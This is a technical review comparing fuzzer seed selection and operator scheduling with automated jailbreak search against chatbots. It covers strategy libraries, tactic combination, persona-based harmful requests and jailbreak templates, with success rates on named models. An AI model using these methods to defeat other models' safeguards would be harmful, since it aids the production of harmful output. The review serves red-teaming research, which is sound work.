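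The team then ran AFL++ 30 times from each seed, for up to 24 hours. It crashed the program every time from "jello", after 135 seconds on average. It succeeded in 10 runs from "abcde", after about nine hours on average, and in 9 runs from the empty string, after about eleven. The seed "jello" did about as well as "helle", which passes four of the five checks. The slow runs took surprisingly long for a program that gives feedback at every letter, so the ranking of the seeds is more trustworthy than the absolute times.

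To find seeds like "jello" in real collections, Qian and colleagues switch off the checks that block such seeds and see which files then reach new code. On eight real targets, this added 3 to 40 seeds to the usual selection. The average gain per target was modest, between 0.2 and 51.4 edges, but two configurations of the tool exposed two bugs that all the other selection methods missed. The selection had a two-hour limit. For most projects, keeping a random sample of the discarded files would be simpler.

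Using several sources of seeds probably matters more. *Selecting Initial Seeds for Better JVM Fuzzing* (2024) compared three collections of Java programs as seeds for testing Java virtual machines, the software that runs compiled Java. One collection exposed 19 inconsistencies that the other two did not, another exposed 14, and the third exposed 8.

### Libraries of attack strategies

For a chatbot attacker, the counterpart of a missing value is a strategy that the attacker model seldom generates. The builder can describe the strategy in the attacker's prompt, just as a fuzzer inserts a dictionary entry. The chance of trying the strategy then depends only on how often the search picks that entry and how faithfully the model follows it, not on how often the model would generate it unprompted.

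*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) started with a library of 37 hand-written strategies from earlier research. After a failed attack, REPRO classifies the refusal and recommends a type of strategy to try next. If the library has nothing suitable, a language model writes a new entry, which stays in the library for later runs. The library grew to 58 strategies in 14 families. All 21 synthesised strategies are grouped into one family because of their origin, so we can't tell from the number of families how many of the 21 are new ideas. REPRO normally shows the attacker model only the eight most promising entries at a time, for much the same reason that CDFuzz gives each seed its own dictionary.

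REPRO succeeded against all 36 models tested. In the runs where Alotaibi and Ahmed counted queries, it sent the target a median of 24 per goal. However, the same judge steers the search and scores it, and the search stops as soon as that judge accepts an answer, so any reply the judge wrongly accepts counts as a success. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found no measurable gain from the failure analysis that triggers new entries, so there is no evidence yet that growing the library helped.

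WildTeaming uses a much larger collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics gathered from the internet, which it combines at random in the attacker's instructions. Choosing one request and two tactics allows more than 8 trillion combinations. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same requests and tactics but replaces the random choice. In each round, the system draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network picks one it predicts will succeed, using a form of bandit selection, which the next section explains. The network learns from the judge's verdict on the resulting attack.

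They compared the two methods over 10,000 attempts on each of three open-weight models. The network had a "subtle" setting that favours exploration and an "aggressive" one that favours what has already worked. These are the results for Llama-3-70B, the hardest target:

| Method | Successes | Different requests | Different tactics | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
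| Subtle setting | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Aggressive setting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The aggressive setting had five times as many successes as random combination but used 22% more distinct requests, so it returned to the same requests about four times each. The subtle setting had far fewer successes but found the most distinct requests, and its attacks were no more alike than those from random combination. The pattern was the same on the other two models. The subtle setting is the better choice for a team that wants to know where a model is weak, even though its success rate here is about a third of the aggressive setting's.

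Richer instructions also increased variety. On Llama-3.3-70B, the aggressive setting had 5,579 successes from 1,900 requests with one tactic per instruction, and 3,711 successes from 2,725 requests with three.

The network's training transferred to other targets. After training against Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama-3-70B with no further training, compared with 8.8% for random combination. Testers can therefore train the network on a model that is cheap to run before testing an expensive one.

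### Does seeding tie the search to known attacks?

The tactics that succeeded against Llama-3-70B fell into nine families, including fictional framing, role-play and obfuscation. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that these categories match those already documented for the source data. On this evidence, the system is a more efficient way to find known weaknesses.

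*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) argues that seeds themselves cause this narrowness, and it generates attacks without any. Its attacker model receives a description of a persona, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and writes a harmful request from that person's point of view. A second model predicts how many of six small chatbots each request would break. The 820 requests predicted to break all six form the AutoRed-Hard set, and the 6,342 predicted to break five form AutoRed-Medium.

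AutoRed-Hard succeeded 81.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 43.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ReNeLLM, which rewrites harmful requests and sets them inside another task, had the highest success rates of the seed-based methods tested, with 74.9% on GPT-4o and 9.7% on Claude. GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written templates, succeeded 5.5% and 0.6% of the time. But these figures can't show whether removing the seeds helped, because AutoRed's prompts had already passed a filter for predicted success. When Diao and colleagues had the attacker model rewrite 50,000 prompts that scored zero, only 618, or 1.2%, scored five or six in the first round.

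The diversity scores are better evidence. On a scale where higher means less alike, AutoRed's prompts scored 0.80 (Medium) and 0.83 (Hard) when compared with one another, while the seed-based methods scored between 0.29 and 0.67. A large distance from the seeds does not show that a method searched widely. GPTFuzzer scored 0.908 for distance, higher than AutoRed-Medium at 0.887, although it is not clear what that distance means for a method without seeds. GPTFuzzer's prompts were still fairly similar to one another, as you would expect if it wraps different requests in similar templates.

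Even the first kind of score may mostly reflect subject matter. AutoRed's personas come from many industries, so its prompts mention many different things, but they tend to use the same strategy of posing a professional question in a realistic technical setting. Diao and colleagues' own training experiment suggests that the prompts have much in common. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,000 AutoRed-Medium prompts paired with refusals, along with 7,000 ordinary instructions, AutoRed-Hard's success rate on that model fell from 70.4% to 0.4%. ReNeLLM's fell only from 44.6% to 19.4%, and the rate for CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, rose from 2.6% to 3.7%.

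The objection is partly right, because seeds do pull the search towards what people have already tried. But an attacker without seeds depends instead on its personas and the habits of one language model. A sensible design uses a library and reserves some of the budget for free generation, meaning attempts that don't use the library. If 90% of tries use the library, an attack that only free generation can produce takes ten times as many tries to find as it would with no library.

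### Removing one family

A builder can measure how much a search depends on its library by removing one attack family and checking whether the search finds it again. The builder first runs the search with the full library to confirm that the family works against the target. The builder then deletes every entry, seed and example in that family and runs the search again with the same budget. Someone who doesn't know which run each success came from labels the successes from both runs.

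The deletion has to include anything the attacker retains from earlier runs. REPRO's library carries over from one run to the next, and Zymet and colleagues' network would still favour combinations similar to the deleted ones unless it was retrained from scratch. Closely related families can also spoil the test. An attacker that still has role-play in its library will easily return to fictional framing, so it is worth repeating the test with both families removed.

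Suppose the family accounts for 50 successes in 10,000 tries with the full library and 2 in 10,000 without it. The library made those successes about 25 times as frequent. If the family has no successes without the library, the formula from the first section gives an upper limit on its chance per try. A family with a chance of 3 in 10,000 would have appeared at least once with a probability of 95%, so the true chance is probably lower than that. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent. They are not independent in a search that builds on its own successes, so such a search needs several separate runs.

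To run the same test on a fuzzer, the builder deletes "8BIM" from the dictionary and any file containing it from the seeds, then sees whether the fuzzer still reaches the code behind jhead's check for that string. Zalewski's experiment in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* was a similar test, since the seed contained nothing of the JPEG format. AFL recovered the format only with feedback on partial matches, which jhead's check doesn't provide.

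A language model attacker may recover a known strategy, such as fictional framing, from memory, because it has probably read about it many times during training. Its success at recovering known families therefore overstates its chance of finding strategies that nobody has described. Estimating how many unknown families remain requires other methods, which a later section covers. Failure to recover a family is more informative, because a search that can't find a well-known strategy that works against the target is unlikely to find an obscure one. In that case, the builder should change the operator or the attacker model before running more tries.

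## Deciding how often each operator is used

Once a builder has chosen the operators, seeds and dictionary, the attacker still has to divide its tries among the operators. The best division depends on the target. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg, 2018) describes two small programs that illustrate this. The first is a text server whose commands start with keywords such as "REQUEST". Bit flips often damage the keyword, so inserting whole keywords or copying earlier commands works better. The second parses a binary format without keywords, so inserting keywords wastes tries, and inserting random bytes and adding small numbers to the length fields works better. A fuzzer with fixed selection chances will suit at most one of these programs. A scheduler changes the chances during the run, based on what has worked so far.

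### Operators as slot machines

Most schedulers treat the choice of operator as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays on several slot machines, called arms, whose payout rates are unknown. The gambler must divide those plays between the machine that has paid best so far and the others, which might pay better. In a fuzzer, each operator is an arm, and the reward is 1 if the input it produces reaches new coverage and 0 if it doesn't.

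A standard rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound", gives each operator j the score

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

and uses the operator with the highest score. Here x̄ⱼ is the operator's average reward, nⱼ is the number of times the fuzzer has used it, and n is the total number of uses of all operators. The square root is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as the fuzzer uses the operator and slowly grows while the fuzzer neglects it.

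Suppose a fuzzer has three operators and tries each once, and only block copying finds new coverage. Then n = 3, every operator has a bonus of √(2 ln 3) = 1.48, and block copying scores 1 + 1.48 = 2.48. The next tries might go like this:

| Try | Bit flip | Block copy | Dictionary | Operator used | New coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.48 | 2.48 | 1.48 | Block copy | No |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.67 | Block copy | No |
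| 6 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.79 | Bit flip (tie) | No |
| 7 | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.89 | Dictionary | Yes |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.89 | Dictionary | |

A greedy rule, which always uses the operator with the highest average, would never have gone back to the dictionary. Block copying had succeeded once, so its average would have stayed above zero however often it failed afterwards, while the other two averages would have stayed at zero.

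Real fuzzers find new coverage much less often, which weakens UCB1. Suppose a fuzzer has spread a million tries evenly over 32 operators, and the best operator succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Each operator's bonus is then about 0.03, or 30 times the best operator's average reward, so UCB1 still chooses almost evenly. A variant called UCB1-Tuned also accounts for how much the rewards vary, which cuts the bonus to about 0.004.

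### What each scheduler learns

Karamcheti and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each operator's unknown success rate. If the distribution starts as Beta(α, β), it becomes Beta(α + s, β + f) after s successes and f failures. The standard method draws one value from each operator's distribution and uses the operator with the highest draw. An operator with few tries has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high and it gets another chance. Karamcheti and colleagues started all 16 of AFL's operators at Beta(1, 1000). Every ten minutes, they drew a new value for each operator and made its chance of selection proportional to that value.

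AFL stacks up to 128 edits on one input, so one can't tell from a success which edit deserves the reward, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. The team reduced it by always stacking four edits, the number that had worked best in two-hour trials on other programs. They then compared fuzzers on 75 test programs, where each fuzzer's score was the number of code paths it found divided by the most found by any fuzzer compared. Thompson sampling averaged 0.93, and AFL without its slow systematic stage averaged 0.84. Thompson sampling also found 1,336 crashing paths to AFL's 780, though many paths can lead to the same bug. Some of the gain came from the stack size, since fixing it at four had alone raised the score from 0.82 to 0.85 in the trials. The fixed stack may also have hurt results on who, a program in the LAVA-M set of planted bugs, where Thompson sampling found 106 bugs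 and AFL found 201, perhaps because AFL could still make many edits at once.

*MOPT* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2019) uses a particle swarm to adjust every operator's chance of selection together. The swarm is a group of candidate settings, each of which moves partly towards its own best earlier position and partly towards the best position any candidate has found. MOPT is widely used as a baseline, but its record is mixed. In the havoc study by Wu and colleagues, it covered nearly three times as many edges as AFL. But it spent 16.3 of its 24 hours in havoc, and havoc alone did almost as well without learned chances, so the comparison is weak evidence about the swarm's effect.

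Wu and colleagues' scheduler uses two layers of bandits, both running UCB1-Tuned. The first layer is a single bandit that chooses among AFL's seven stack sizes. The second has a separate bandit for each stack size, which chooses between unit and chunk operators, and the fuzzer then picks operators of that type at random. With so few choices, the bandits quickly gather evidence about each one. The choice of type also matters a great deal. In tests with one type at a time, unit operators' share of the edges ranged from 18% on xmllint to 95% on tiff2bw. The bandit version covered 34,574 edges on average, 11.1% more than plain havoc. Both versions spent the whole 24 hours in havoc, so this is a fair test of scheduling.

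SLOPT, by Koike and colleagues, avoids the credit assignment problem by using only one kind of operator in each stack. It learns which operator to use and, for each operator, how many times to apply it to seeds of different lengths. On SQLite, it most often chose a single edit for seeds under 100 bytes and 64 edits for seeds between 10,000 and 100,000 bytes. A scheduler that ignores the seed would have to compromise between the two.

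A scheduler can also fail if it learns from different seeds than it is used on. Karamcheti and colleagues combined Thompson sampling with FairFuzz, a fuzzer that concentrates on seeds reaching rarely executed code. The combination scored 0.57, far below Thompson sampling alone at 0.95 and FairFuzz alone at 0.88. They suggest that the chances of selecting each operator reflected all the seeds, while FairFuzz was mutating a small, unusual group.

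*DARWIN* (Jauernig, Jakobovic and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the problem by only switching operators on or off. The fuzzer picks at random among the operators that are on. DARWIN chooses the settings with an evolution strategy, which starts from a parent setting and makes four copies, each with one switch flipped. Whichever of the five settings finds the most new paths becomes the next parent. DARWIN runs this process on five parents in parallel.

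DARWIN was tested on MAGMA, a benchmark that puts known bugs back into current software. Of the 21 bugs that at least one fuzzer found, DARWIN was the fastest to find 15 and MOPT the fastest to find four, while AFL found only 12 at all. Each fuzzer had just three runs of five hours, so the individual times are uncertain. In longer runs on ten programs, DARWIN covered only 1.7% more edges than AFL. DARWIN needed about 1,491 mutations per coverage gain, compared with 1,982 for AFL and about 1,485 for MOPT. But MOPT's calculations slowed the fuzzer so much that DARWIN ran 48% more tests per second. An ordinary fuzzer runs thousands of tests a second, so a good scheduler also has to use little computation.

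MuoFuzz, by Kitsios and colleagues, learns which operators work well one after the other. It begins with the same count as in their experiment on pairs of edits, where N(i, j) is the number of coverage-increasing inputs from operator i followed by operator j. It then builds longer stacks step by step. After operator i, the chance of choosing j is

N(i, j) / Σₘ N(i, m)

where the sum runs over all the operators that could come next. MuoFuzz had the highest median coverage on 10 of 13 programs, counting one on which all three fuzzers tied. Its medians were at most 4.4% above those of AFL++, but it typically needed only 15 hours to match what AFL++ covered in nearly 24. On MAGMA, it found four bugs that AFL++ missed, one of which MOPT also missed.

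SLOPT is based on the assumption that different operators in a stack seldom help each other, and Koike and colleagues found no serious loss of coverage when each stack used only one kind. MuoFuzz is based on the opposite assumption, and Kitsios and colleagues found that some pairs do help each other. Both findings can be right if most new coverage needs only one kind of edit and a minority depends on a particular pair.

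### Comparing them on the same fuzzer

Most of these results come from different fuzzers, programs and years. Koike and colleagues made a more direct comparison by adding five schedulers to AFL++ and running each version 30 times on ten programs. One of the schedulers, CMFuzz, chooses operators based on the seed's contents. Each fuzzer's score is its median coverage gain on a program as a percentage of the best fuzzer's gain on that program, averaged over the ten programs.

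| Scheduler | What it learns | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (AFL++) | Nothing | 92.8 |
| MOPT | Chances for all operators together | 92.1 |
| Two-layer bandit | Stack size, then unit or chunk | 95.7 |
| CMFuzz | Operator, given the seed | 96.4 |
| Thompson sampling | Chance for each operator | 97.6 |
| SLOPT | Operator, and stack size by seed length | 99.3 |

SLOPT's creators ran the test and had to write some of the rival versions themselves, so SLOPT's lead is less convincing than the general advantage of the bandit methods. MOPT covered significantly less than AFL++ on four of the ten programs. None of the schedulers found significantly more bugs than AFL++ on MAGMA. SLOPT found 48 distinct bugs across all its runs and AFL++ found 45.

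The same team also compared eight bandit rules inside SLOPT on another ten programs. Thompson sampling had the best average score, 98.8, while UCB1 scored 93.8 and AFL++ without a bandit scored 89.4. This makes Thompson sampling a good first choice for a builder who wants one default.

### The most that reweighting can gain

Changing how often a fuzzer uses each of its k operators can make a discovery that takes one mutation at most k times as likely per try as using them all equally. Let aⱼ be the chance that one application of operator j makes the discovery. With equal use, the chance per try is the average, (a₁ + … + aₖ)/k. The best possible scheduler would use only the operator with the largest aⱼ, which can't exceed the sum a₁ + … + aₖ, or k times the average. The improvement reaches a factor of k only if just one operator can make the discovery. If two operators are equally likely to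 make it and the others can't, the limit is k/2.

If a discovery needs l edits to the same input, there are kˡ equally likely sequences of operators, so by the same argument the speedup is at most kˡ. With 32 operators, the limit is 32 times for one edit and 1,024 times for two. The larger limit applies only when all the edits have to happen in one try. If the search can save its progress after each edit, each step becomes at most k times faster, and so does the whole search.

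AFL++ gives its operators unequal starting chances, between 2% and 4.3%. By the same argument, the limit for a one-step find is 1 divided by the operator's starting chance, or a factor of between 23 and 50.

These limits are small compared with what a new operator or dictionary entry can do. Suppose the only operator that can write the four-byte marker from the previous section produces four random bytes in the right place. If the fuzzer uses that operator in one try out of 32, at 1,000 tries a second, it needs about 4.4 years on average to write the marker. Perfect scheduling reduces this to 50 days, while the dictionary in that section's example took 21 minutes.

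If no operator can produce the input, every aⱼ is zero and no scheduler can help. Even when one can, the probability may be too small for reweighting to matter. In Wu and colleagues' tests on jhead, the constraint-solving fuzzer QSYM covered 4,516 edges, while the other fuzzers averaged 1,063. The researchers' bandit version of havoc didn't close that gap.

In practice, schedulers gain much less than the theoretical maximum. DARWIN, for example, needs 1,491 mutations per coverage gain, a speedup of about a third over AFL, which has 15 operators. One reason is that several operators can often make the same discovery. Another is that different discoveries need different operators, so a scheduler that speeds up one discovery slows down another.

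### When early rewards starve an operator

The operators that find the most early in a run may not be the ones needed later. Suppose a fuzzer has two operators, A and B, and in the first hour A makes 49 finds and B makes one. If the scheduler then chooses operators in proportion to their past finds, B gets 2% of the tries. If everything still undiscovered can only be found with B, the search is 25 times slower than with an equal split. B's share will recover as it makes more finds, but slowly, because it gets so few tries.

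MuoFuzz has an extreme form of this problem. If a pair of operators makes no finds during training, N(i, j) = 0, so by its formula the fuzzer never chooses that pair afterwards. Adding a small number to every count would keep all pairs possible. Kitsios and colleagues tried starting the training an hour later, but performance fell because by then the fuzzer was making too few finds to learn from.

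Jauernig and colleagues found some evidence that the best mix of operators changes during a run. They saved the mix DARWIN was using at the end of a 24-hour run and kept it fixed throughout a new run. DARWIN covered 4.4% more edges on average when it could adjust the mix as usual than when the mix was fixed.

One reported case looks like starvation. On cxxfilt, a tool that decodes function names, DARWIN and MOPT began concentrating on two operators after about 40 minutes. Plain AFL overtook both at about the same time and finished with 2,425 edges to their 2,327 and 2,333. But AFL also ran 83% more tests per second than DARWIN on this program, which might explain the result without starvation.

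Exploration terms limit the harm from neglecting a useful operator. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, chooses an operator at random with probability ε and otherwise uses the one with the best average. With k operators, each gets at least ε/k of the tries. A discovery that needs a neglected operator therefore takes at most 1/ε times as long as it would if all operators were equally likely, or five times as long if ε is 0.2. UCB1 has no fixed minimum, but its bonus for rarely tried operators eventually brings a neglected one back. Thompson sampling also keeps trying uncertain operators, though less and less often if they keep failing.

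Another option is to give old results less weight, so that early finds matter less over time. In Koike and colleagues' comparison, two versions of Thompson sampling that adapt to changing rewards had slightly better average ranks than the ordinary version but slightly lower scores. Discounting old results therefore seems less important than having some exploration.

Chatbot attackers are more exposed to starvation if they count every success as a reward. A fuzzer rewards each new edge only once, so an operator that finds no more new edges stops receiving rewards. But a prompt that breaks a chatbot can bring the same reward repeatedly, so the scheduler can keep favoring the operator that produced it.

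The same trade-off arises at other levels. *BandFuzz* (2025) uses a bandit to divide computing time among whole fuzzers, because giving that time to whichever fuzzer is currently doing best neglects those that do better later. Watkins (2026) applies Thompson sampling to a network protocol fuzzer that can alter both the sequence of messages and their contents.

### Five language-model operators

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) applies epsilon-greedy scheduling to prompts, giving a language model five ways to change a request: rephrase it, add a misleading detail, present it through an adversarial persona, add conflicting requirements, or place it in a jailbreak template. The target is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model chosen because it fails easily. Its tasks involve reasoning, following instructions or using tools. A panel of three models judges each reply, and the search stops when the panel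 confirms a failure or after five attempts.

With ε = 0.2, the scheduler picks a random operator in 20% of attempts and otherwise uses the one with the best record in that task category. Khandelwal did not test other values of ε or compare the scheduler with random choice. All 45 seeds led to a failure, so the success rate can't show whether the scheduling helped.

The number of attempts is more informative. Instruction-following tasks took an average of 2.4 attempts, and the other two categories took 1.1. The operators that succeeded also varied by category. Misleading details accounted for nine of the 20 recorded successes on reasoning and tool use, but for none of the ten on instruction-following. All the successes from rephrasing and jailbreak templates were on instruction-following. Pooling the three categories would have hidden this difference from a scheduler.

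The operator record is too small to support a ranking:

| Operator | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading detail | 16 | 56% |
| Persona | 13 | 62% |
| Conflicting requirements | 11 | 64% |
| Rephrasing | 4 | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 2 | 100% |

These add up to 46 attempts and 30 successes, so the record appears to cover only 30 of the 45 seeds. The two operators with perfect records were also the least used. They may have been underused, but an operator that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times out of four. The attempts weren't equally hard either. From the second attempt on, only the more resistant seeds were left, and a different model, GPT-4o-mini, could take over the rewriting.

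Khandelwal also reports that some sequences of operators always succeeded, such as adding conflicting requirements and then using a jailbreak template. MuoFuzz learns this kind of pattern, but in Khandelwal's 46 attempts on 30 seeds, one operator followed another only 16 times. There are 25 possible ordered pairs, so most appeared at most once.

A scheduler needs a lot of data to compare operators. Telling an operator that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes about 95 attempts with each, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Those attempts have to be on comparable seeds, and each category of task needs its own set. With a budget of a few dozen attempts, the builder should divide them evenly among the operators and record the results by category. With thousands, a bandit algorithm is worthwhile, provided it keeps a minimum share of attempts for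 every operator and the builder compares it with an even split on the same seeds.

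## Testing a language model as a mutation operator

Khandelwal's five operators are five instructions to one language model, so a scheduler that switches between them may still get much the same text each time. The builder of a fuzzer can read its list of edits and work out what each one can produce, but a language model has no such list, so the builder has to sample from it to learn what it produces.

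### Why a request for a variation gets a typical one

In pretraining, its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It gives high probability to wordings and ideas that were common in the collection, so when asked for another version of a prompt, it will usually return a common kind. Rarer kinds still turn up in proportion to their share.

Most chatbots then go through preference training, in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to write answers that score well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this stage removes much of the remaining variety, because raters favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias, and they write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

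r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is its probability before preference training, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The distribution that does this best is

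π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so training raises their original probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1.

Suppose an attacker model has four ways of rewriting a request, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% before preference training. If γ is 2, training changes these to 78.6%, 19.6%, 1.8% and 0.02%. For a 95% chance of seeing the rarest rewrite at least once, the attacker needs 299 tries before training and about 13,700 after it. If γ is 3, it needs about 730,000 after training.

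*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other, according to a model without preference training, had 42 to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the model used to measure predictability. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the paper averaged the log-probability over each answer's tokens and the formula uses the total. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, so part of the effect could be sound judgement by the raters.

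The same team measured how varied a 70-billion-parameter model's answers were at successive stages of training. On a scale where 0% means all the answers have the same meaning, variety fell from 22.5% before any fine-tuning to 5.3% after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. *PRISM* (2026) points out that repeated samples from such a model revisit the same paths, and that rare but stronger outputs become harder to find.

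In an extreme case, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models told to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the leading option was ahead by more than 14 nats, which is equivalent to odds of about 1.2 million to one. Doubling the sampling temperature would flatten the probabilities but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

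*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less varied or more varied than the text it was trained to imitate, depending on the model and the data. A builder therefore can't know how narrow a particular attacker model is without testing it.

### Asking for several versions at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A single typical joke satisfies a request for one, but a typical list of five contains several different jokes. Averaged over the models tested, the method raised variety from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes.

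Most of the gain came from asking for a list. Requests for five answers without probabilities scored 18.3%, 29.6% and 58.8% on the same tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many answers, allowing up to 100 answers. GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them, while Llama 8B's was 92.4% without and 93.8% with. An attacker model should therefore write several versions per call, but it doesn't need to state probabilities.

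### Adding a second model

Using several attacker models may widen the search only a little, because different models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It used cosine similarity, a score based on meaning that is 1 for identical texts. Answers from one model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from one company wrote the same motto word for word.

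Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. Two answers to the same request that express different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggested.

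The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a plot of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw a large group comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. The remaining variety came from many rare comparisons. Neither team reports how often people would choose the river, which has been a common metaphor since antiquity.

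Both analyses suggest that a second model will often repeat the first one's most common idea. But rare ideas do exist, and a different prompt may bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The poet wording more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread in meaning. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the change was not statistically significant. Because a similarity score can improve while the number of ideas barely changes, labelling and counting an attacker's strategies is a safer way to measure their variety.

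### Three hundred mutations without selection

In a normal search, a builder can't easily tell whether the operator or the selection rule causes a lack of variety. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to study the operator alone. They gave a language model a program and asked for a mutated version. Any valid result became the next input, however well it worked. They ran each chain for 300 accepted mutations, then counted the distinct programs in it.

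The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a small artificial language with conditions, loops and actions. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as which action the agent takes or which direction it checks. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward, otherwise do nothing".

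The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the mutation instruction and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. When an output broke the rules of the language, the model could retry up to five times before a fallback model took over. For comparison, another 150 chains used a classical operator that replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one.

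The classical operator visited about 270 programs and 143 structures per chain. The median language-model chain visited about 10 structures, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. In those chains, more than 93% of mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. Most chains found nearly all their new programs in the first 50 to 100 steps.

From the medium-sized starting program, five wordings that asked for slight, minor or small changes produced only 10 to 41 distinct programs each, although the language allows about 2 billion programs with the same structure. The starting program has five sensor checks, each with four possible types and three possible directions, six actions of four possible kinds, and one choice between "and" and "or", which gives 12⁵ × 4⁶ × 2 combinations.

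Counting only distinct texts can overstate how varied the mutations are. When told to make "small adjustments" to the largest starting program, the language model produced 241 distinct programs, nearly as many as the classical operator, but those 241 had only seven different structures.

Many of the instructions asked for small changes, which a model can keep making forever without altering the program's structure. That may explain some of the lowest counts, but it doesn't explain why chains kept returning to the same few programs. Even the neutral instruction "Generate a modified version of the program" led to only 9 to 17 structures.

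### How much the wording and the model matter

Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the wordings 30 times each from the medium-sized program, with these average results:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
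| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The best wording was about as varied as the classical operator, but with the worst, most chains stayed on one structure throughout. Gurkan and colleagues found the effect of wording hard to predict. From the smallest program, an instruction to introduce "a change to the existing structure" gave 7 structures, and one asking for a version "with structural changes" gave 47. But their full results show a rough pattern. Only five of the 50 wordings reached 20 structures from all three starting programs, and all five asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes, so a builder can try wordings of that kind first.

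A single chain is not enough to judge a wording. In the first experiment, the exploratory wording was run only once from the same medium-sized program, and that run visited 162 programs and 86 structures, far below the wording's later average.

The team also ran the four wordings on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, with reasoning turned on so it could work through a problem before answering, visited up to 301 programs and 225 structures. The 301 includes the starting program, so every step reached a new one. Models that explored widely with one wording tended to do so with the others, and the two models tested with and without reasoning both explored more with it.

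This comparison is weaker than the one between wordings, because each model had only one run per wording, always from the same starting program. GPT-5 Mini without reasoning could finish its chains only with a higher retry limit and a fallback model that did use reasoning. The size of the reasoning effect is therefore uncertain, although its direction was consistent.

It is also unclear how far the counts carry over to attack prompts. Models are trained on much less of an artificial grid language than of English or Python. With more familiar material, they might produce a wider range of forms, or they might repeat the same ones more often. Gurkan and colleagues also counted program structures without running the programs. Swapping "turn left" for "move forward" keeps the structure but can change where the agent goes, so some of the chains may have varied more in behaviour than in form.

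### Two-step cycles

Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Suppose the model's most likely change to program A produces B, and its most likely change to B restores A. If each change has a 95% probability, the chain stays in the loop for 20 steps on average. At 99%, it stays for 100 steps. Further mutations are then mostly samples from q(x′ | A) and q(x′ | B), so a failure that is hard to reach from both programs remains hard to find.

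In one representative chain, Gurkan and colleagues found that most of the 300 steps alternated between two programs. Other chains stayed in one small group of programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to a very different group and got stuck there. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the model has run out of forms.

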